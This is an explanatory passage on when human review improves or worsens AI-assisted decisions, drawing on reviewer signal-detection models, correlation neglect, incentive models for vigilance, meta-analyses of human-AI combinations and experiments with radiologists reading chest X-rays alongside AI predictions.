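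Now suppose a rule change makes the calculation harder, so the officials get it right only 60% of the time. They are as alert as before, but their catch rate falls to 37.5% and their wrong-override rate doubles to 4%. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, they correct 37.5 errors and introduce 36, so review loses almost all its benefit. This office would gain more from giving its officials a reliable calculator than from telling them to be more alert.

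### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

The catch rate and the wrong-override rate usually rise and fall together, because a more suspicious reviewer overrides more decisions, both incorrect and correct. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people decide whether a faint signal is present, separates how suspicious a reviewer is from how well he can tell correct decisions from incorrect ones. In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) traces the idea of treating a human monitor as a signal detector back at least to Sorkin and Woods (1985).

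In the simplest version, each file gives the official an impression of how doubtful the AI's decision looks, which we can express as a number. For right decisions, these numbers follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong decisions, they follow a curve of the same shape with a higher average. The distance between the averages is the official's sensitivity, written d′. He overrides the AI whenever the number is above his decision threshold, t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

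wrong-override rate = 1 − Φ(t)

catch rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

A wrong-override rate of 2% means the threshold is 2.05. Since the officials catch exactly half of the wrong decisions, the average wrong decision lies at the threshold, so their sensitivity is also 2.05. The table shows what happens if they keep this sensitivity and move the threshold.

| Threshold | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors after review, if the AI makes 100 | Errors after review, if the AI makes 20 |
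|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 71% | 6.7% | 89 | 71 |
| 2.05 | 50% | 2.0% | 68 | 30 |
| 2.92 | 19% | 0.17% | 82 | 18 |

Lowering the threshold to 1.5 catches 21 more of the 100 errors but turns 42 more right decisions into wrong ones. Raising it to 2.92 catches fewer errors but also spoils fewer right decisions. The higher threshold makes the result worse with the AI that makes 100 errors, but with the AI that makes 20, it means that review cuts errors by about 11% instead of raising them by 48%.

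The threshold that leaves the fewest errors is:

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d′

The best threshold for overriding the AI rises as the AI's errors become rarer, because the official needs stronger evidence before an override is more likely to be right than wrong. If missing an error does k times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the fraction (1 − e)/e, where e is the AI's error rate, becomes (1 − e)/(ke), and the best threshold is lower when k is greater than 1.

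In this model, a reviewer who always uses the best threshold never makes the results worse. The harm at low error rates comes from reviewers who keep overriding as readily as they did with a worse AI. But reviewers who adjust correctly also catch a smaller share of errors. For the officials in the last row, the catch rate falls from 50% to 19%. A manager who tracked only that rate might conclude that they had become careless, even though they no longer add more errors than they correct.

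The officials would need a sensitivity of about 2.66 to close 32% of the gap again with the AI that makes 20 errors. Training, more time or access to the wage slips might raise their sensitivity that far, but a warning to distrust the AI only moves their threshold.

In the image experiment by Fügener and colleagues, some people also saw how certain the AI was of its answer. They gave less weight to wrong advice, but also slightly less to right advice, and their accuracy was almost the same as without the extra information. This looks like a shift in their threshold for accepting advice.

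The model simplifies by assuming that suspicion can be reduced to a single number, that the two curves have the same shape, and that the official's threshold stays the same throughout the day. To choose the best threshold, he also needs to know the AI's error rate, which he may never have been told.

### Errors that people and AI share

A reviewer can be accurate overall and still have low sensitivity to the AI's errors if the two tend to get the same cases wrong. In the 1,000-case sample, officials working alone are right on 87% of all cases but on only 60 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would be right on about 87 of those 100. They do worse because applications with confusing records tend to mislead both the officials and the AI.

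*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for complementarity. People and machines must make different errors, and each must be more confident when it is more likely to be right. If their errors differ but their confidence doesn't track accuracy, nobody can tell whose answer to use.

How different a person's and a machine's errors must be for combining their answers to help depends on how far apart the two are in accuracy. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) works out this relationship for image classification. In its model, the person and the machine each have an internal score for every possible label, and the correlation between their scores measures how much they tend to err together. The person reports one label with low, medium or high confidence, while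 the machine gives a probability for each label. A statistical procedure uses images with known answers to estimate how accurate and how correlated the two are, then combines their answers on new images.

The test of the model used 4,800 images with varying amounts of added noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Adding a person to a machine therefore brings more independent judgement than adding a second machine.

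This independence can make up for lower accuracy, but only up to a point. The estimated correlations are roughly 0.33 between person and machine and 0.71 between two machines. With these values, the paper's formula implies that a mixed pair beats two machines only if the person is at least about 72% as good as the machine at separating the right label from the wrong ones (in the model's units). If the correlation between person and machine were 0.6, the person would have to be about 93% as good. The limit also applies when the machine is the weaker partner. When Steyvers and colleagues used AlexNet, a relatively weak image classifier, the mixed pair did not always beat two people.

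These results are more favourable to people than a study of review would be, because no person decided whether to override the machine. A statistical procedure weighted the answers appropriately, and with ideal weights the formula implies that adding a person never makes a single machine less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues also define complementarity more strictly than usual, requiring a person and a machine together to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Their work is good evidence that human answers contain information that machines lack, but it does not show whether a reviewer would use it.

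### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and an AI is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy patients are far more common. If the two judge independently, both flags raise it to 83.1%.

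Now suppose the doctor and the AI rely on the same feature of the same X-ray and always flag the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this will believe the probability is 83.1%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reports it among radiologists.

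Amin and colleagues model how correlation neglect affects decisions. A person estimates a quantity, such as an applicant's true income. There are many small pieces of evidence about it, all equally informative and with independent errors. The person and the AI each have some of this evidence, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but treats the AI's estimate as independent of his own. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth.

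Reliability is measured as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a source's error. Write p for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h for that of the person's evidence, a for that of the AI's, and T for the sum of the three. The expected losses are:

person alone = 1/(p + h)

AI alone = 1/(p + a)

person with AI = 1/T + 2λa/T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. It is zero when the person and the AI share no evidence, because the person is then right to assume that they share none. Otherwise it reflects both how little the AI adds and how much evidence the person counts twice. If p and h are both 1, the best arrangement depends on the overlap and the AI's precision as follows.

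| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | a below 1.55 | a above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | a below 0.68 | a from 0.68 to 1.10 | a above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | a below 1 | never | a above 1 |

Amin and colleagues call these three regions impairment, complementarity and automation. In the middle row, a weak AI of precision 0.5 raises the person's loss from 0.500 to 0.507, since he learns little and counts most of it twice. At 0.9, the new evidence outweighs the double counting and the loss falls to 0.488, lower than for either alone. At 1.3, the loss is 0.463 for the person with the AI but 0.435 for the AI alone, so the office would do better to leave him out.

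Review helps as long as the person with the AI does better than the AI alone, so it can be worth keeping even when there is impairment in this sense. At a precision of 0.5, the weak AI alone has a loss of 0.667. As in Office B, adding the person is a large improvement on the AI alone, even though he would do slightly better without it.

That boundary exists only because people misuse the evidence. If they allowed correctly for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, seeing its estimate would never make them less accurate, and they would always improve on the AI as long as they had any information it lacked. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI improves and people do not learn to use it better. They suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, and training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

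In the model, overlap is also a fixed property of a field of work. A better AI draws more evidence from the same accessible pool, so the share of that evidence that people already know stays about the same. New sensors or a change in how people work would alter the overlap. Nobody can yet place a benefits office or a hospital ward in the table with confidence, because measuring overlap in real settings is left to future research. The table is therefore more useful for explaining why results differ between fields than for predicting them.

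### When partial checking pays

Even if checking took no time, as assumed so far, an office might do better to review only some decisions, because the break-even point applies to any group of cases as well as to all cases together.

The AI that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases is below the officials' break-even point of 3.8%, so having them review every case would raise the total to about 30 errors. Reviewing only the riskier cases could lower it. Suppose 14 of the errors are among 200 applications with irregular earnings (an error rate of 7%) and 6 are among the other 800 (0.75%). If the officials review only the 200, they correct 7 errors and spoil about 4 right decisions, so the total falls to about 17. This assumes that they correct errors and spoil right decisions at the same rates in both groups, and that the office can identify the riskier group in advance.

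Reviewers' limited time is another reason to be selective. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses government audit data to simulate checks on food benefits in the United States. Caseworkers, rather than AI, make the first decision here, and AI helps to find their mistakes, but reviewers still have to choose where to spend their time. Under one strategy, a statistical model ranks the cases by risk, and reviewers search set parts of the riskiest ones, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting any errors in it. Under another, an AI flags specific discrepancies, which take 5 minutes each to check. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown.

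On these assumptions, correcting an error takes about 8 minutes of checking flags (5 ÷ 0.64). Searching a part of the file that has a 10% chance of containing an error would take 200 minutes per success. Chohlas-Wood finds that review guided by risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines the scores with AI flags. The combination keeps its advantage under many changes to the assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag these errors as well as assumed. An AI also can't flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

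Lijo asks how long someone should spend on a single piece of work. He assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, that the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution, and that the reviewer never damages a correct draft. He sets the average time to find an error at 5 minutes, the time to repair it at 10, and the cost of missing it at 600 minutes of work for someone later on. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above:

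average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − time to repair it) = 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%

Above that rate, a reviewer who knows how often the AI makes errors should check for longer when errors are more common. At an error rate of 10%, he should spend about 12 minutes and will find 92% of the errors. At 2%, he should spend about 4 minutes and will find 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after his review. A better AI therefore saves this reviewer time but does not make the finished work more accurate, until it is so good that he should stop checking.

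This result differs from the earlier table because the reviewer now chooses the catch rate. Reviewers also lose time when they misjudge the AI's error rate. A reviewer who believes that an AI with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time will check for less than a minute. He saves about 12 minutes per task, but the errors he misses take up so much time later that the total loss is 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

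Lijo's assumption that reviewers never spoil a correct draft makes checking look better than it is. Counting spoiled drafts would raise the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. An office would also need evidence before it stopped checking. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

### Paying for vigilance

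The reviewer in Lijo's model cares about the harm errors do to everyone. A real reviewer makes the effort of checking, while other people get the benefit. Bastani and Cachon, researchers at the Wharton School, show how this mismatch grows as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls their result the human-AI contracting paradox. As errors become rarer, a firm has to pay more to keep people vigilant. It may therefore rationally delay adopting a better AI, run the AI without oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

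*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives a more general version. In its model, an employer cannot see how carefully a worker checks the AI's answers, and pays according to whether the final answers are right. The worker knows the AI's error rate and chooses the effort that suits him best. More effort makes him more likely to correct an AI error, and he never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

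Suppose an official would need at least €1 to make up for the effort of checking a file properly, and that checking raises the share of errors he catches from 0 to 50%. The office pays him a bonus for every file that is right at the end. At an error rate of 10%, checking changes the result in 5% of files, so the bonus must be at least €20 to make the effort worthwhile. The minimum rises to €100 at an error rate of 2% and €2,000 at 0.1%. The office has to pay the bonus on nearly every file, because nearly every file is right even without checking.

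Yin and colleagues prove that under these payment schemes, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/e as the error rate e falls. Paying only for a random sample of checked files doesn't help. More complicated schemes may slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit.

The result depends on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. At an error rate of 2%, a €100 fine for every wrong file would give the official the same reason to check, and if he did, he would owe it in only 1% of files. Dismissal and professional liability work somewhat like fines, although they have limits. The model also leaves out officials who check carefully because they care about the applicants. Wharton claims that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the contracting model cannot establish this because it assumes purely self-interested workers. The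 pay problem is separate from any loss of attention measured in experiments with rare errors.

Employers might respond by making the AI worse. In a related model, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, find that an organisation that wants human effort is more likely to give people the final decision and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for mistakes. In the benefit office, reviewers would then concentrate on the applications with irregular earnings.

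Yin and colleagues propose that employers deliberately make the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for correcting it. Workers choose their effort before they know which tasks are tests. The reward for effort then depends on the share of planted errors and the size of the bonus, not on how often the AI errs by itself. In their simplest example, full effort costs the worker half a unit, and the share of errors the worker corrects equals the share of tasks with planted errors times the bonus. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10 units, the worker corrects half of the errors, whether the AI's own error rate is 10% or 0.1%.

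This model assumes that workers never change a right answer to a wrong one, so it leaves out the problem that makes a good AI hard to review. In an office where 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong and another 5% of files contain planted errors, an official who wants the bonus should override decisions as if about 7% were wrong. He will then override too readily on the real files and change more right decisions to wrong ones. The office would also need to include files it knows to be right and reduce the bonus when he changes them.

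## What pooled experiments show

Researchers can test whether reviewers are usually good enough at telling an AI's wrong decisions from its right ones by combining many experiments in a meta-analysis, which estimates an average effect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

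They searched three research databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment in which people and an AI worked on a task together. It also had to give all three performance figures, with enough detail to calculate how much participants varied. They registered these rules in advance, which made it harder to choose studies that suited a conclusion. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and supplied 370 results, because many experiments tried several designs or measured performance in several ways.

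In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, so most of the evidence concerns something close to review.

### How to read the effect size

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the percentage of images classified correctly or the error in a price estimate. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around their average. Hedges' g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

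Suppose officials decide 80% of files correctly without an AI and 85% with one, and the standard deviation between officials is 10 percentage points. Then g is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the officials' accuracy varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same improvement would give a g of 1. So g can be large even when errors fall only modestly, and nobody can convert it into the gap closed without the original data.

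### The average result

On average, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (g = +0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). The officials in Office A showed the same pattern, doing better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone.

Neither figure compares the combination with the AI alone. The supplement to a preprint of the paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives the average for that comparison as +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62). So adding a person to the AI probably helped a little across all the experiments, although the interval just includes zero. The headline loss of −0.23 is not evidence that review usually makes an AI's decisions worse.

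The confidence intervals describe the average effect, but results varied widely between experiments. Of the 315 results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human-AI combination was more accurate than the AI alone in 165 and less accurate in 150. An organisation could therefore predict very little about its own reviewers from the average alone.

### Whether the human or the AI was better alone

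Much of the variation depends on whether the human or the AI was better to begin with. The table gives the average g for each comparison, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Combination compared with | AI better alone (249 results) | Human better alone (121 results) | All 370 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| AI alone | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) | +2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) | +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
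| The better of the two | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

Each row comes from its own statistical model, so figures that ought to match within a column differ slightly.

When people were better than the AI, people using it did much better than the AI alone and somewhat better than people alone. When the AI was better, people using it still did better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone. This last difference (−0.53) is the loss that matters for review.

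Vaccaro and colleagues mention both overreliance and the opposite habit of ignoring good advice, but only ignoring good advice can push accuracy below the AI's own. A reviewer who overrelies on the AI to the point of accepting every decision is still exactly as accurate as the AI.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong illustrates the split. It used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. Involving them raised the error rate from 27% for the AI alone to 31%, so the gap closed was −15%. When classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which closed 63% of the gap.

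Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but Fügener and colleagues' condition implies that part of the split would appear even among people who ignored right and wrong advice equally often. But such people would have scored between 73% and 81% on the bird task, so the participants who reached 90% must have had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

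Outcomes can improve with a better model even if review starts to make the AI's decisions less accurate, so the meta-analysis doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. For example, if an AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and accuracy after review rises from 84% to 88%, review goes from adding four points to subtracting two, but more applicants receive the right decision than before.

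### Kinds of task, explanations and confidence

The effect also depended on the kind of task. When people chose among options or gave a number, as they do when reviewing automated decisions, the average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). When they created something, such as a text, it was +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference is statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero.

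The preprint's supplement shows that results differ greatly by type of decision. Compared with the AI alone, the combination averaged −0.17 (−0.47 to 0.13) for yes-or-no answers, +0.87 (0.40 to 1.34) for choices among several categories and −0.77 (−1.19 to −0.34) for numbers. The result for numbers may be poor because people settle between their own estimate and a better one from the AI, as Hemmer and colleagues saw in their house-price experiment. Only 24 results concern numbers, though, which is too few to be sure that officials in a benefit office would make calculated amounts worse.

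On average, neither explaining the AI's answer nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference, though designers often hope these features will help reviewers catch more errors. Against the better party, g was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 with a display of confidence and −0.29 without one. These comparisons are across experiments that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns half of its participants to see an explanation.

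Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work. Their four results averaged +0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87), which is too uncertain to establish a benefit. In one, an AI estimated whether it or a person was more likely to be right about each image, and assigned the image accordingly. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

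### How far the result applies

Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now old. Experiments with simpler statistical models averaged −0.59 against the better party, while those with deep learning, the method behind today's systems, averaged −0.02. Another 65 results came from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which researchers simulate the AI. The average rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect.

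This rise may have occurred because later experiments more often used an AI that was weaker than the participants, and not necessarily because people became better at working with AI. People's gain over working alone was about 0.6 in each of the first three years, while the combination's result against the AI alone went from −0.21 in 2020 to +0.82 in 2022, which is consistent with this explanation.

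Many participants had no professional stake in the task. Crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, supplied 164 of the 370 results. The average loss was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, but the experts were also in experiments, where a mistake harms nobody.

The typical experiment was also too short to test how reviewers handle rare errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study gave participants 30 cases in a single session. An AI with a 2% error rate would average fewer than one error in 30 cases, so researchers who want to see how people respond to errors need a much worse AI or a selection of cases on which it fails. Cabrera's AI was wrong 27% of the time. At that rate, reviewers improve accuracy if they are more than 2.7 times as likely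 to change a wrong decision as a right one. At a 2% error rate, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely. Because higher error rates make it easier for reviewers to help, the experiments' averages may overstate what review can add to a very accurate system.

Selective publication is a smaller worry for the main result. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in the comparison with the better party, and the average effect there stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single result, experiment or paper they left out. They did find signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the true gain there may be smaller than the estimated 0.64.

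### What the peer reviewers objected to

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' comments on the paper as *Peer Review Information*. One referee complained that a single average "masks important information" and asked for separate results depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. The researchers added them to the supplement. Another referee objected to calling a gain over people alone "weak synergy", since a person also does better with Google or Word than without them. The researchers now call it "augmentation".

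A third referee objected that organisations keep people involved in bail decisions or radiology because they fear rare, serious errors, and that average performance doesn't measure how well people prevent those errors. The referee added that even an error rate of 1% or 0.1% can cripple a software system.

A plain accuracy score does ignore how serious each error is, as the objection says. But the objection does not show that reviewers prevent disasters, and the pooled experiments contain little evidence either way. The researchers replied by recommending measures that weight errors by their seriousness. They also suggested that comparing people who use an AI with people working alone suits such high-stakes settings. That comparison cannot show whether reviewers prevent disasters, because people can do better with an AI than without it and still miss every dangerous error it makes.

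### A reanalysis: did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most participants never found out whether their answers were right. Someone who gets no feedback has little basis for learning when the AI fails. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results.

The average against the better party was −0.17 without feedback (95% interval −0.37 to 0.00) and +0.12 with it (−0.28 to 0.34). The evidence for a difference was tentative, but it was stronger among experiments in which the AI explained its answers. The average in those experiments was −0.31 without feedback (−0.48 to −0.11) and +0.30 with it (−0.18 to 0.48), although only 24 results combined explanations with feedback. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

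If the pattern holds up, explanations may help people who can check them against outcomes but mislead people who can't, which would narrow the earlier finding about explanations. However, none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so some other feature of the ten papers could be responsible. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis accounting for each of the original study's other characteristics, the direction of the results stayed the same.

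In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This stops people from making a good AI's decisions worse, but agreeing with it more often cannot by itself make them more accurate than the AI. For that, they must also learn to recognise its mistakes. A benefits official may have little chance to learn this, because he hears of a mistake only months later through an appeal, if at all.

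### A larger analysis of generative AI

In October 2026 the same team released a meta-analysis that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, and the average effect was +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). They again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. That average effect was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight experiments that had unusual results.

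The second average uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because the other experiments never tested the AI by itself, so more than nine in ten results cannot be used to tell whether a person added anything to the AI. The trial *From Tool to Teammate* did test the AI alone. Clinicians scored 75% with traditional resources and 82% to 85% with a language model. The model alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

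The new analysis confirms the 2024 result on the main comparison in both papers. It also gives less reason to expect the upward trend of 2022 and 2023 to continue with newer systems, although differences in the tasks make the two averages hard to compare directly. Like the earlier figure, −0.35 combines cases in which the AI was better with cases in which the person was. In decision tasks, the AI alone significantly outperformed people, so a loss relative to the better of the two will usually be a loss relative to the AI.

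AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the new study. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model rechecked random samples. This agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers. These checks are reassuring but small, and two AI models can make the same mistake. The study is also not a fully independent replication, because the same researchers chose the question and the statistical method.

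In the new data, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone. That gain could arise because explanations persuade people to accept the answers of a better AI, in which case the pair would do no better than the AI alone. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results even when compared with the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). This favours routing work to one or the other over having a person check every answer, but the researchers compared many features without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they present the finding as a hypothesis for controlled experiments.

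## Experiments with professional reviewers

Many participants in the pooled experiments were online workers, and professionals might make better reviewers. Researchers have tested this idea with radiologists and teachers, and with law students who did the work of court staff.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, the radiologist gave the probability that a condition was present and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. The AI, an academic image classifier called CheXpert, also gave a probability for each condition. Its developers had trained it on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and its predictions used only the patient's X-ray.

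The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, which contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Every radiologist worked under all four combinations. Most saw different patients each time, but 68 judged the same patients both with and without the AI. For 33 of those 68, the researchers left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient to make the radiologists less likely to remember the AI's answer.

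Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the reference. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity (where something other than air fills part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The researchers compared people and AI by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition receives a higher probability than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologists' own reports and the AI's predictions scored 0.88, so the reports contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

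The radiologists failed to turn this knowledge into better decisions. When they saw the AI's probabilities, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18.3%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's opinion. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4.0% closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the radiologists would have matched the panel better by adopting the AI's predictions.

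An AUC measures how well probabilities rank patients, regardless of the cut-off between yes and no, so it doesn't give a catch rate or a wrong-override rate. The researchers also recorded yes-or-no decisions about follow-up. Across all four combinations, 73.2% of these decisions agreed with the panel.

The average also combines gains and losses that cancel out. Confident AI predictions that a condition was absent helped radiologists, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate. The AI helped radiologists who were unsure without it and reduced the accuracy of those who were confident that the condition was absent.

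### Underweighting and double counting

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own view. They worked with odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × evidence in the AI's prediction + d × log(odds before)

The evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have b and d both equal to 1 and count only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know.

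The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view. Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of a condition is 50%, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by nine. Her estimate should rise to 90%, but with a weight of 0.26 it rises only to about 64%. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Open distrust does not explain it, since only 16% of participants said in the final survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares its own experiment on AI recommendations with the radiologists' data, also reports automation neglect.

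The AI made some judgements worse because radiologists also double counted shared evidence, a mistake that Amin and colleagues model. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the best estimate than before.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI gives 30% from the same image. Because 30% is well above 10%, she treats the prediction as separate evidence of the condition and, with the estimated weight of 0.26, raises her estimate to about 59%. But her 50% already reflects the shadow, and the AI's estimate is lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered it.

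Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how double counting would affect them. In 22.5% of assessments, double counting would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI's prediction increased the average distance from the panel's answer by 4.2 percentage points. In 52.4%, it would move the estimate in the right direction but possibly too far, and the distance grew by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1%, it would not overshoot, and the distance fell by 9.5 points. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel, which is consistent with the lack of an average effect.

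Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This does not fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

They then calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed condition. For airspace opacity, if a missed condition is harmful enough, the best policy sends 51% of cases to a radiologist, most of them without the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist decide every case alone, this policy reduces the harm from wrong decisions and saves about $4.90 per patient.

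Such a policy largely replaces review with a division of labour. The AI's prediction determines whether a radiologist decides a case, but the radiologist rarely sees that prediction. The calculation assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might judge cases differently if they knew that they received only the uncertain ones. It also assumes that the double counting would continue. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would give many more cases to radiologists who see the AI's prediction.

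### How the effect varies with the AI's error

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 15 chest conditions, using data on 140 radiologists from the same project. Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The AI's effect on average error differed considerably between radiologists, from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. These changes are meaningful because the radiologists' average errors without the AI ranged only from about 6 to 14 points. In Agarwal and colleagues' larger sample, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI.

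The effect also depended on how wrong the AI was. The table shows how much the radiologists' average error changed when they saw the AI's prediction. A minus sign means they became more accurate.

| Size of the AI's error (points) | All predictions | AI's probability too low | AI's probability too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | −0.7 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| 20 to 40 | +1.5 | −2.7 | +2.9 |
| 40 to 60 | +3.6 | −2.1 | +5.0 |
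| 60 to 80 | +6.6 | +3.6 | +7.0 |
| Over 80 | +16.8 | no cases | +16.8 |

Radiologists therefore followed bad predictions enough to become less accurate, even though they gave the AI too little weight overall. Both mistakes come from failing to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, so a person can underuse the good advice and still be misled by the bad.

Review may still have been useful in the last row's cases, despite the harm shown there. The AI alone was wrong by more than 80 points, so a radiologist whose error grew by 17 points could still have been much closer to the panel than the AI. The row is also based on only 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in the first.

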